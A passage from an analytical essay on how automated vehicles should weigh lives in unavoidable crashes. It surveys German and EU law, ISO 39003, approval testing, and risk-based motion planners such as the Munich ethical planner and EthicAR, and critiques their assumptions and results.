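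The judges then rejected several arguments for allowing a hijacked plane to be shot down. They called the idea that people consent to this risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers will die within minutes anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. They added that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. Pilots and cabin crew had testified that information from a hijacked plane is vague, arrives through unreliable channels and can be out of date within seconds. Finally, the state could not rely on its duty to protect people on the ground, because it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

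The court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers. Attackers can stop at any time, so the state treats them as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences of their actions. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the court struck down even this power because the federal parliament had no authority to pass the provision.

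This version of dignity is broader than a ban on using people as tools. Shooting down the plane would have worked just as well if the passengers' seats had been empty. In trolley terms, the passengers resemble the man on the side track more than the man on the footbridge. The court still held that the state would be killing them as a means to save others. By the same reasoning, a law that required cars to swerve onto the pavement and kill one man to save five passengers would probably be unconstitutional in Germany. The man on the pavement has a stronger complaint than the airline passengers, since he was in no danger until the car turned.

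The ruling binds the state, though, and carmakers are private companies. The court also declined to say how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a plane without authorisation. The ruling clearly excludes a statute that makes such killing lawful, and a statute or regulation requiring cars to sacrifice bystanders would come close to that.

### Whether the ruling forbids saving the greater number

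The Ethics Commission accepted that lawmakers should follow the ruling, but noted that it is controversial among constitutional lawyers and philosophers. It argued that some programming to reduce the number of victims is compatible with the ruling. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest of even those it later harms. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although a few people will suffer serious side effects and nobody can identify them beforehand.

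An example shows how much depends on the condition about equal measure. In a hypothetical town of one million people, 20 car occupants a year die in a certain type of crash. A program that swerves would prevent 12 of these deaths but kill two people on the pavement. If everyone in the town drives and walks equally often, each person's yearly risk falls from 20 in a million to 10 in a million, and the vaccination argument works. If instead 100,000 of them never travel by car but walk as much as everyone else, their risk from these crashes rises from zero to two in a million, while the car users' risk falls from about 22 to about 11 in a million. The program still saves ten lives a year, but it no longer meets the Ethics Commission's condition.

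Real towns are more like the second version, so the condition excludes many programs that would save lives. The condition clearly allows measures that help everyone, such as better brakes or lower speeds in the rain, which hardly anyone would call offsetting.

The contrast the report draws also has a problem. The hijacking law, the Aviation Security Act, was a general rule too, and parliament passed it before anyone knew which passengers would be on which plane. If not knowing who the victims will be were enough to make a program acceptable, it should have counted in the act's favor as well. A defender of the Ethics Commission could answer that the minister would eventually have given an order to kill particular people, while no one gives such an order to a car. That difference is real, but a bystander might reasonably doubt that it matters whether a minister gave the order or an engineer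 wrote it in advance.

The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong and held that nobody has a duty to die for others. But they said a manufacturer need not be liable for such a death. A death caused by a malfunctioning airbag is also a wrong, but the airbag's maker is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce the risk.

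The members could not agree about people who are all in danger already. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches a junction, with three people on one path and one on the other. Neither choice endangers a bystander who was safe. The report says that it "would appear reasonable" to choose the path that kills the fewest people, but it also acknowledges the disagreement and recommends further study. The disagreement is understandable. The airline passengers were also in danger already, and the court had ruled that this made no difference. But the state could have left the plane alone, while the car will hit someone on either path.

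Rule 9 therefore forbids less than its ban on offsetting suggests, but how much less is unsettled. A designer who wanted to stay clearly within it would program the car to brake in its lane and never steer towards someone who was safe, and would focus on preventing such situations.

### The German act and its ordinance

In 2021 Germany became one of the first countries to allow level 4 vehicles in regular service. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, describe the act as the government's attempt to take the legal lead in vehicle automation. The rule on harm trade-offs is in section 1e(2) of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill for the act. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

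- The system aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must damage one of several legally protected interests, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

In its explanatory notes, the government traces these conditions to the Ethics Commission and to the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life. It says the clause is so general because nobody could list every possible dilemma, and a detailed rule would therefore leave gaps.

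The clause turns rule 7 and the first sentence of rule 9 into law. It omits the rest of rule 9, which bans offsetting victims, permits reducing the number of injuries, and protects uninvolved people. A car that swerved towards one person to save three would not violate the condition on personal characteristics, but the Ethics Commission left open whether it would violate the constitution.

An ordinance that followed a year later, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds a rule that a car must not rank another person's protection below its occupants' when it can protect the occupants' lives only by endangering that person's. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody inside or outside it, but it has no duty to make a swerve that puts someone else at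 risk.

The ordinance protects uninvolved people less strongly than the ethics code does. Rule 9 of the code says that a car's occupants must not sacrifice an uninvolved person, while the ordinance only forbids ranking that person below the occupants. In the case of the truck and the man on the pavement, the ethics code forbids the swerve, but the ordinance might allow it, because counting all six people equally puts five on one side and one on the other. However, the ordinance extends its protection to other drivers and cyclists, whom the ethics code may not count as uninvolved because they are taking part in traffic.

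### The EU expert group and the EU regulation

The European Commission set up its own group of 14 independent experts in 2019. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), lists seven guiding principles, including dignity, justice and solidarity, and makes 20 recommendations on safety, data and responsibility. One member's presentation, *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (Mladenović, 2021), puts first the recommendation that these vehicles should reduce physical harm to people.

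The experts endorsed the earlier bans on using age and gender in crash-avoidance software. They considered dilemmas rare and thought other safety questions more urgent. Under their principle of dignity, nobody's fundamental rights, such as the right to life, may be sacrificed for other social goods. This rules out trading a life for smoother traffic, but it is less clear whether it rules out trading one life for five, since the five people have the same right. The group also recommended redressing inequalities in vulnerability between road users, which might mean that cars drive differently around pedestrians and cyclists.

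Two years later came binding rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate that a vehicle design meets the technical requirements, before it can sell that design across the EU. This regulation sets the requirements for the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, and three points in its Annex II bear on equal treatment:

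- Point 2.1.1.1: in an unavoidable choice between risks to human life, the ADS must not give any weight to personal characteristics.
- Point 2.1.1.2: the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to the protection of people inside.
- Point 2.1.2: the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take account of road users' vulnerability.

The last point is weaker than the other two because it uses "should" rather than "shall". None of the three mentions numbers. The paragraph above them requires the ADS to minimise risks to the safety of occupants and other road users. A manufacturer could interpret this as an instruction to minimise total risk, or as an instruction to keep everyone's risk low, which would not permit raising one person's risk for the sake of the rest.

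These points remain in force after the amendment of March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changes the first three articles, corrects parts of Annex III, and adds an Annex V for cars that park themselves. It leaves Annex II unchanged and confirms that all fully automated vehicles must meet it. Self-parking cars must also avoid every collision with anyone who crosses their path, which is realistic in a car park, where they may drive no faster than 30 km/h.

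### Where the texts conflict

The table compares the rules on the three claims. It includes ISO 39003 for comparison.

| Text | Personal characteristics | People outside and inside | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Must not count | Occupants must not sacrifice the uninvolved, but have no duty to sacrifice themselves | No offsetting of victims; general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
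| German act, 2021 | Must not count when lives are at risk | No rule | No rule |
| German ordinance, 2022 | Applies the act | Outsiders must not rank lower | No rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Must not count when lives are at risk | Outsiders must not rank lower | No explicit rule |
| ISO 39003, 2023 | Must not count | The car must not risk its occupants' lives to protect others | The larger group has priority if the difference is clear |

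ISO's guidance on passengers conflicts directly with EU law. A carmaker that followed ISO's guidance never to risk occupants' lives for others would be giving its passengers' protection priority over that of people outside the vehicle, which EU law forbids. The binding regulation prevails over the voluntary standard, so the carmaker would probably have trouble getting type approval.

Under EU law, however, it would be enough for the software to count the passenger and the pedestrians equally. The car would not have to hit a wall and endanger its passenger to spare five pedestrians. Equal treatment favours the five only if the number of people at risk matters, and a designer who agreed with the German Ethics Commission that nobody can be obliged to die for others might still keep the car in its lane. Similarly, the Commission would not require the driver on the hillside to go over the cliff,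 but a car that counted everyone equally and added up the lives would go over it.

The EU point on vulnerability conflicts with ISO's first-detected rule less than it appears to. Suppose a car must hit either a cyclist, who would have a 60% chance of dying, or another car, whose driver would have a 10% chance. Under ISO's rule, the car hits the cyclist if it detected the driver first. An engineer who took the cyclist's vulnerability into account would have it hit the other car. But the EU point covers the whole strategy for avoiding collisions, so a carmaker could also follow it by making its cars slow down earlier near cyclists and apply ISO's rule only in the last half second.

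A less obvious conflict lies within the EU regulation. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact. If a collision at a certain speed had a 20% chance of killing a 30-year-old pedestrian and a 40% chance of killing an 80-year-old, a planner that estimated each person's risk as accurately as possible would steer towards the 30-year-old. This would take account of vulnerability, but it would also weigh people by age, which point 2.1.1.1 forbids.

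The natural solution is to base "vulnerability" on how someone is travelling. The planner would then use one injury curve for all pedestrians and another for all car occupants. The regulation supports this reading where it gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. Wheelchair users are harder to classify, because a wheelchair is a way of travelling but using one also reflects a person's physical condition. The regulation lists them with cyclists and scooter riders among the road users a car must detect.

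The ban applies only when the car can't avoid risking one life or another. A car may still slow down more for a child on the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run into the road and nobody else is put at risk. A carmaker that removed all information about age from its software to comply with the ban might make the car more dangerous to children.

### Rules outside Germany and the EU

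In 2026, the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, described Germany as an international forerunner in legislation on automated driving. Explicit bans on weighing personal characteristics are less common elsewhere. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard and doesn't list characteristics that a car must ignore. In the United States, the federal road safety agency asked developers in 2016 to explain how their vehicles handled ethical conflicts, as part of a voluntary safety assessment. It dropped the request a year later.

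A regulator can protect people equally without mentioning equality. For example, the limits on swerving in UN Regulation 157 protect a pedestrian on the pavement regardless of the pedestrian's age or the number of people in the car. It is also much easier to test whether a car stays within these limits than whether it acted for a banned reason.

### What an approval authority could check

The EU rules on equal treatment are legally binding, but so far officials have little guidance on how to apply them. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the manufacturers and authorities who work with the regulation, gives no guidance under the heading for emergency operation, which includes all three points. It discusses at length how a manufacturer can show that its vehicle is safe enough overall, with one death per ten million hours of operation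 as a possible threshold. A car could meet that threshold while prioritizing its passengers over other people, because an overall death rate doesn't show who died.

The manufacturer's paperwork won't settle whether a vehicle treats the people at risk equally. A manufacturer must describe its software architecture, safety concept and specifications for emergencies, but the EU's template has no heading for how the system ranks people. In Germany the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the act's conditions. The federal motor transport authority can demand access to software and algorithms, and must withdraw its approval if the declaration proves false.

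For a traditional planner, that access could be enough. An inspector could see whether the list of objects records anyone's age or sex. If every person on foot appears only as "pedestrian", with a position, a speed and a size, the planner has no age to weigh, although size hints at it. The inspector could also check that the planner gives harm to passengers no more weight than harm to others.

With an end-to-end network, the authority would have to test behaviour instead. The camera images contain many clues to age and sex, and the network may have learned to respond to them without anyone intending it. The authority could simulate unavoidable crashes in many scenes, running each one twice, first with a child on the left and an adult on the right, then with their places swapped. If age doesn't affect its steering, the car should steer left equally often in both versions.

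Such tests need many runs. Suppose the car steers left in 50% of scenes with the adult and 45% of scenes with the child. The authority would need about 1,600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% rate of false alarms. To detect a difference of one percentage point, it would need about 39,000 of each. This is feasible in simulation, provided the network responds to simulated children as it does to real ones.

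The result would be harder to interpret than to produce. Children are smaller and move less predictably than adults, and the car might turn away from the child for either of those reasons rather than because of age. The authority could use a short adult for comparison, or make both figures stand still, but it could not remove every difference except age. Age can also affect the outcome earlier, during detection. If the system detects children later than adults, it will hit more of them, even though it gives no weight to age. The regulation forbids an ADS to "provide for" such weighting, so a lawyer could argue that an unintended weakness in detection is a safety defect, not a breach of the ban.

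The rule about outsiders is somewhat easier to test, because it concerns risks that a tester can vary. In a simulated crash, the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall. The tester keeps the passenger's risk of death from the wall at 5% and raises the pedestrian's risk until the car swerves. If it swerves only when the pedestrian's risk passes 20%, it weights the passenger's life four times as heavily as the pedestrian's. Equal treatment would mean swerving at about 5%.

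A car that always brakes in its lane would fail this test, since it would never swerve into the wall. Yet its designers may have picked that policy because it is predictable, without giving the passenger any priority. The authority would have to decide whether point 2.1.1.2 concerns the reasons for a policy or its effects. If it concerns effects, the simple braking rule that many engineers prefer may be illegal wherever a swerve would mainly endanger the passenger and would reduce a pedestrian's risk by more than it raised the passenger's. If it concerns reasons, it would be very hard to show that a network violates it, because the network was never given any reasons.

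The German Ethics Commission anticipated part of this problem. Its rule 18 allows manufacturers to use systems that keep learning on the road only if these systems don't undermine the other rules. BMVI's report also recommends that a neutral body collect important scenarios and develop common acceptance tests from them. A shared collection of paired crash scenes would at least let authorities compare different manufacturers' cars.

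Crashes on real roads will add only limited evidence. The EU regulation requires the car to record when an emergency manoeuvre began, where it was, and which software version was running, but not which paths it considered and rejected. After a fatal crash, an investigator could establish that the car had swerved, but would need the original sensor data and a copy of the software to find out what else it could have done.

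## Fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving

A car could treat everyone equally in an unavoidable crash and still leave cyclists too little room on all its other trips. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right raises the cyclist's risk, and moving left raises the passenger's, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Nobody gets hurt on almost any trip, but over millions of trips, the car's usual position in the lane, the gaps it accepts when merging and its speed past parked vans will affect who gets injured.

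Geisslinger worked with a group at the Technical University of Munich that wants to replace trolley cases with an "ethics of risk". IEAI's *New article autonomous driving ethics from trolley problem to ethics of risk* describes this approach as covering every situation on public roads. Hölzer warns that a system optimised for fewer crashes might simply shift danger from people in cars to pedestrians or cyclists.

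### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that judges each manoeuvre by how the worst-off person would fare. It uses Rawls's "original position", in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. In the overtaking example, you would know that you were going to be the passenger, the cyclist or the oncoming driver, but not which one or how likely each was. Rawls thought that a self-interested person in this position would guard against the worst outcome. You would therefore agree to the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst-off person fares best.

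Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. The same procedure works with expected harm, by picking the manoeuvre whose greatest harm to any one person is lowest. That harm is 5 units, to the cyclist, if the car passes close (option A), and 3 units, to the oncoming driver, if it swings wide (option B), so the algorithm picks B, whereas the total-harm rule picked A.

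This derivation depends on ignoring the odds. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone in the original position should assume an equal chance of being anyone. A self-interested person would then choose A, for the same reason that Contissa and colleagues gave for minimising total deaths. Rawls's reasons for setting the odds aside applied to a society's basic institutions, where a bad choice could ruin someone's whole life and gains above a decent minimum matter much less. They probably don't apply to a difference of two units per million passes. A better argument for B may be that real road users don't have an equal chance of being in each position, so a cyclist who never travels by car could fairly complain about a rule that assumes they do.

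In 2018 Keeling objected that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of whoever is worst off. Suppose the oncoming vehicle were a bus carrying 40 people, and swinging wide gave each of them 4.9 units of harm. Maximin would still have the car swing wide, because 4.9 is less than 5. This would spare the cyclist 4 units of harm and impose a total of 196 on the people in the bus. The rule ignores how many people lose and how much they lose, as long as none of them ends up worse off than the cyclist would have been.

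The objection is strong against maximin as the only rule, but weaker against a planner that gives the worst-off person some extra weight and also counts everyone else. The Munich group built a planner of roughly this kind, and Leben was later an examiner of Geisslinger's thesis on it.

### How the Munich planner estimates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user it has detected. The design follows the EU expert group's recommendation to combine several principles when managing risk. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023, and the code is open source.

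The planner first estimates how likely a collision is at each moment. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner then calculates the probability of contact from this spread and the shapes of the vehicles.

It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. It starts from the sudden change in speed that the impact would cause. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, this is:

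Δv₁ = m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2 × v₁ × v₂ × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is doing 5. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The usual logistic curve then turns that change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

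H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a − b × Δv − c))

H is roughly the probability of a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the parameters a, b and c to US crash records, and c depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They used a separate curve for vulnerable road users and left out property damage, age and sex.

A car that is too close to a cyclist for two seconds creates a risk at every moment, but these are all risks of the same collision, so adding them would count it many times. The planner therefore sets the cyclist's risk, R, to the highest value of probability times harm at any moment on the path.

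These estimates account for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for the chance that the sensors have missed someone. Geisslinger adds that the bell-shaped distribution of predicted positions can extend beyond the road to places a vehicle can't reach, which makes collisions on the road seem less likely than they are.

### The cost terms

The planner combines four terms into a single risk cost:

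average risk = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

inequality = the average difference between two people's risks, over all pairs

worst harm = (the largest H)^γ

responsibility discount = r₁ × R₁ + … + rₙ × Rₙ

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − (w₁ ÷ n) × responsibility discount

The average-risk term is the total-harm rule divided by the number of people. In the overtaking example it is 1.67 for option A and 2 for option B. Inequality is 3.33 for A, where the cyclist bears all the risk, and 1.33 for B. (The real planner compares the risks in each possible collision separately, but the three totals are enough here.) If we ignore the other terms, the car reverses the total-harm rule's choice and swings wide whenever the weight on inequality is more than a sixth of the weight on average risk.

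The inequality term also has a serious flaw. A path that gives all three people 5 units of risk has an average risk of 5 and an inequality of 0. Option A, which endangers only the cyclist, has an average of 1.67 and an inequality of 3.33, which also add up to 5. With equal weights on these two terms, the car would rate the two paths equally, even though the first endangers two more people and nobody gains from the extra danger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

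Geisslinger and colleagues call the worst-harm term "maximin" and credit it to Rawls, but unlike Leben's rule, it ignores probability. It measures the worst injury that could happen on a path, however unlikely. If a head-on crash would be worse than hitting the cyclist, the term counts against swinging wide even if the head-on crash is a thousand times less likely, whereas Leben's algorithm would still swing wide. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the term to compensate for the missing probability.

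The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk to people who cause danger. The planner maps the area that each road user could legally reach in the next few seconds. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist must have broken a rule to get there and receives a value of r above 0. Drivers always receive a small r because their vehicles bring more danger to the road, and they also receive one if they could run into the car ahead. The discount is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of autonomous cars because they know the cars will stop.

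This term could easily lead a car to endanger an offender more. The 2022 version of the paper doesn't divide the discount by n. With four road users and an r of 0.5, the offender's risk would have a weight of ¼ − ½ = −¼ (times w₁), so the car would improve its score by increasing that risk. Geisslinger's thesis warns of this problem and includes the division, which keeps the weight in this part of the formula above zero as long as r is below 1.

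Judging responsibility is also hard. A car that swerves may be avoiding something the planner can't detect, and a pedestrian who runs into the road may be fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the planner will never have enough information to judge all such cases correctly, and they leave the values of r to later research.

### The cap on acceptable risk

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it applies before comparing costs. It rejects any path above this cap if a safer one is available. If every path is above the cap, it ignores comfort and speed and chooses by risk cost alone.

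Geisslinger demonstrates the cap with a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a cap, the simulated car overtakes because staying behind the scooter would slow it down so much. With a cap of one in ten million, it stays behind, although it has no rule about scooters or safe distances. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. It looked two seconds ahead in this test, and Geisslinger found that one second could be too short to recognise the danger of overtaking.

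We can infer little about the risk of a whole fleet from a cap on the risk of each manoeuvre. If a fleet gives 400,000 rides a week and ten manoeuvres on each ride reach a cap of one in 100,000, we should expect about 40 serious injuries a week. A cap of one in ten million would reduce this to one every two or three weeks, but the cars would wait more often. Geisslinger and colleagues say that society has to decide how much risk it will accept in return for mobility, and they do not propose a figure.

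### Results against selfish and standard planners

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some scenarios came from recordings of real roads, and others were handmade to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the autonomous car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which had no risk term. Judging by the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner with equal weights on its principles exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed vulnerable road users to much less.

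Geisslinger's thesis repeats the comparison using weights from a survey and tests some of the terms separately. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, where a harm of 1 is roughly one certain serious injury.

| Planner | Autonomous car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users (part of "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
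| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical mix | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The biggest improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused a little over half as much harm as the standard one, and less than half as much to people outside the car, because avoiding a crash usually protects everyone involved.

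Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical mix more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raised the harm to the autonomous car by 0.51. It protected cyclists and pedestrians partly by shifting harm to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

The results, however, give no sign that the fairness terms improved much on the total-harm rule. A planner that minimised only average risk did slightly better than the mix for the autonomous car, for everyone else and in total. The mix did better only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08. These differences are far too small to rank the two planners. A planner that minimised only the worst harm did almost as badly as one that ignored risk, as we might expect of a rule that treats a remote danger like a likely one.

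The cap made a bigger difference. Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the ethical mix reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but harm rose to 12.73 when the cap was ten times stricter. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the other vehicles in these simulations, which follow fixed paths whatever the autonomous car does. A cautious car that slows down may get hit from behind by a driver who would have braked on a real road.

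Fixed traffic also made it impossible to test responsibility, because only the autonomous car could avoid a collision. The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. The winning programs in the two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios solved only 36% and 50% of them. We therefore can't use the harm totals to estimate how many people these planners would injure in a real city. TUM (2023) announced that the group would test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

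### The published critique and the choice of weights

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the critique was that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

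Both complaints seem right. Rawls proposed principles for the basic structure of a society, and the worst-harm term applies a version of one of them to a two-second manoeuvre while leaving out the probabilities. The principles also conflict in the overtaking example, where passing close gives a lower average risk but swinging wide distributes the risk more equally. Most people hold principles that sometimes conflict, so conflict alone isn't a reason to reject them. But when they conflict, the weights determine what the car does, so someone has to justify the weights.

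Geisslinger and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the critique. Geisslinger's thesis, submitted a few months after it appeared, presents the planner as an engineer's first suggestion and an improvement on existing software, not as a complete moral theory. That is a reasonable defence of building the planner, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

Geisslinger used an online survey. Each of nine questions showed two people and two options, with a probability and a severity of harm for each person. Participants judged as outside observers, to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of harm with a severity of 0.6 and left the second person safe. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of harm with a severity of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the worst possible harm, 1.0. Total risk is 0.48 under both options,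 so the choice showed whether a participant cared more about sharing risk equally (B) or avoiding the worst injury (A).

Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, which left 247 participants. Their answers implied average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The three principles therefore describe the way many of these people think about risk, at least in simple cases.

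The survey results are still a weak basis for programming a car. Most participants were men, many were in their twenties, and Germans dominated the sample because Geisslinger had advertised the survey mainly on social media. Their views also varied widely. If one person cares almost only about total risk and another almost only about the worst injury, averaging their views produces a planner that neither would choose.

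The survey also left out two numbers that may matter more than the weights. One is γ. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, so risk and harm were of similar size. On the road, the chance of a collision might be one in 100,000 while the harm would be 0.5. Without a large γ, the worst-harm term would dominate the others, whatever weight people had given it. The other is the weight on risk as a whole against speed and lane position, which determines how long a passenger waits to keep a stranger safe. Geisslinger set that weight by experiment and kept it fixed.

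Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to settle the weights, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose different weights. Letting users choose would bring back the prisoner's dilemma of personal ethical settings.

A simpler design would limit the risk to each person, so that nobody bears too much for other people's benefit, and then minimise the total. A government could debate one number more easily than three weights and an exponent. In the overtaking example, a limit of 4 units would rule out passing close to the cyclist. Geisslinger doesn't report a test of this combination, but the strong results for the cap and for average risk suggest it would be worth trying.

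### Egoistic, altruistic and collective risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners calculate risk from the wrong point of view. An autonomous car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then pulls in ahead may correctly calculate a low risk, because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout. The other driver hasn't seen it coming and has much less idea of what it will do. The same collision can also do far more harm to one party than to the other, as when the front of one car hits the driver's door of another.

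They therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users. The egoistic risk cost adds up the danger to the autonomous car over the next two seconds, given how uncertain the car is about the others' movements. The altruistic risk cost adds up the danger to the others, given how uncertain they probably are about the car's. The collective risk cost is the average of the two:

collective = (egoistic + altruistic) ÷ 2

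The planner minimises one of these costs along with its deviation from the intended route and speed.

Their claim that the 2022 planner accounts for none of these asymmetries goes too far, because its harm model predicts very different injuries for the cyclist and the car's occupants from the same impact. But the planner calculates every probability only from the autonomous car's predictions, and doesn't measure how predictable the car is to anyone else.

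Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 recorded on a US highway. They simulated each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the altruistic and collective costs, assuming in turn that the other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk cost for the autonomous car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered it for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

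These percentages have different baselines, so we can't subtract one from the other. Overall risk is a more informative comparison, and the collective planner did as well as or better than the egoistic one on it. The altruistic planner did worst. It put its own passengers in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. A car that ignores its own passengers' safety can also cause crashes that hurt them and others.

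Considering other people's uncertainty changed how the car drove. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other people had a good idea of the car's plans. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. This seems sensible, and it resembles what a considerate driver does after failing to catch another driver's eye. The collective planner was sometimes faster than the egoistic planner. In the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, it travelled 94.2 metres on average, compared with 92.6 for the egoistic planner.

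The simulations can't show whether this consideration prevents injuries. An unpredictable car is dangerous mainly because it surprises people, who then brake too late or swerve. The other vehicles in these simulations never reacted to the autonomous car, so surprise could raise the calculated risk but couldn't change how they moved. The reductions of 8.4% to 22.3% are therefore in calculated risk rather than in crashes.

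Tolksdorf and colleagues also assumed the uncertainty levels. Models of how other people predict what an autonomous car will do are at an early stage, so the researchers multiplied the planner's own uncertainty estimates by a number they chose, and used the same number for everyone in a scene. In real traffic, a cyclist who has just looked over their shoulder knows much more about the car than a driver whose view of it is blocked by a van.

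### EthicAR and learning under a risk limit

The planners above use a formula to compare possible paths while the car is driving. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) instead uses the formula to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. The resulting system, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a sideways position and the time allowed to reach them, and conventional software turns these into steering and braking.

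During training, the network earned rewards for making progress, keeping to the desired speed and arriving, and lost points for jerky driving, leaving the road and collisions. Li and Okhrin kept ethical risk out of the reward and made it a constraint:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected total risk cost ≤ η

The risk cost combines the Munich planner's terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm, but leaves out its responsibility term. The limit η applies to the cost that builds up over a drive, with later moments counting for less, whereas the Munich cap applies to each manoeuvre. Training enforces η with a penalty that grows while the network exceeds the limit and shrinks while it is below it. Dangerous moments are rare even in training, so the system replays them more often to help the network learn from them.

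Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, 0.6, average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a network trained without any risk cost. Average risk to the car itself fell from 0.082 to 0.029.

Li and Okhrin also trained a selfish version that counted only danger to the autonomous car as risk. At the same limit, it exposed others to a risk of 0.099 and itself to 0.041, both higher than for the ethical version. They conclude that considering other people's safety also makes the car safer.

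That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Once risk is below the limit, the constraint doesn't push the network to reduce it further. The ethical cost counts more kinds of danger than the selfish one, so a limit of 0.6 on it is probably stricter, and the ethical version may have been safer only for that reason. At the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 compared with 0.031. The results also varied a lot between scenarios (the figure of 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074), so 75 scenarios are too few to be confident about small differences.

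One test scenario closely resembles the overtaking example. The car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road, and the oncoming lane is full of traffic. The network trained without a risk cost tried to squeeze past, and so did two simplified versions of EthicAR. The full version stayed behind the cyclist, although its formula gave cyclists no special priority.

Like other learned systems, EthicAR is harder to inspect than a planner with readable weights. Its own weights and limit describe only what Li and Okhrin trained it to do, and three of their four designs did not consistently stay within the limit during training.

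## Traffic law and the careful driver as the standard

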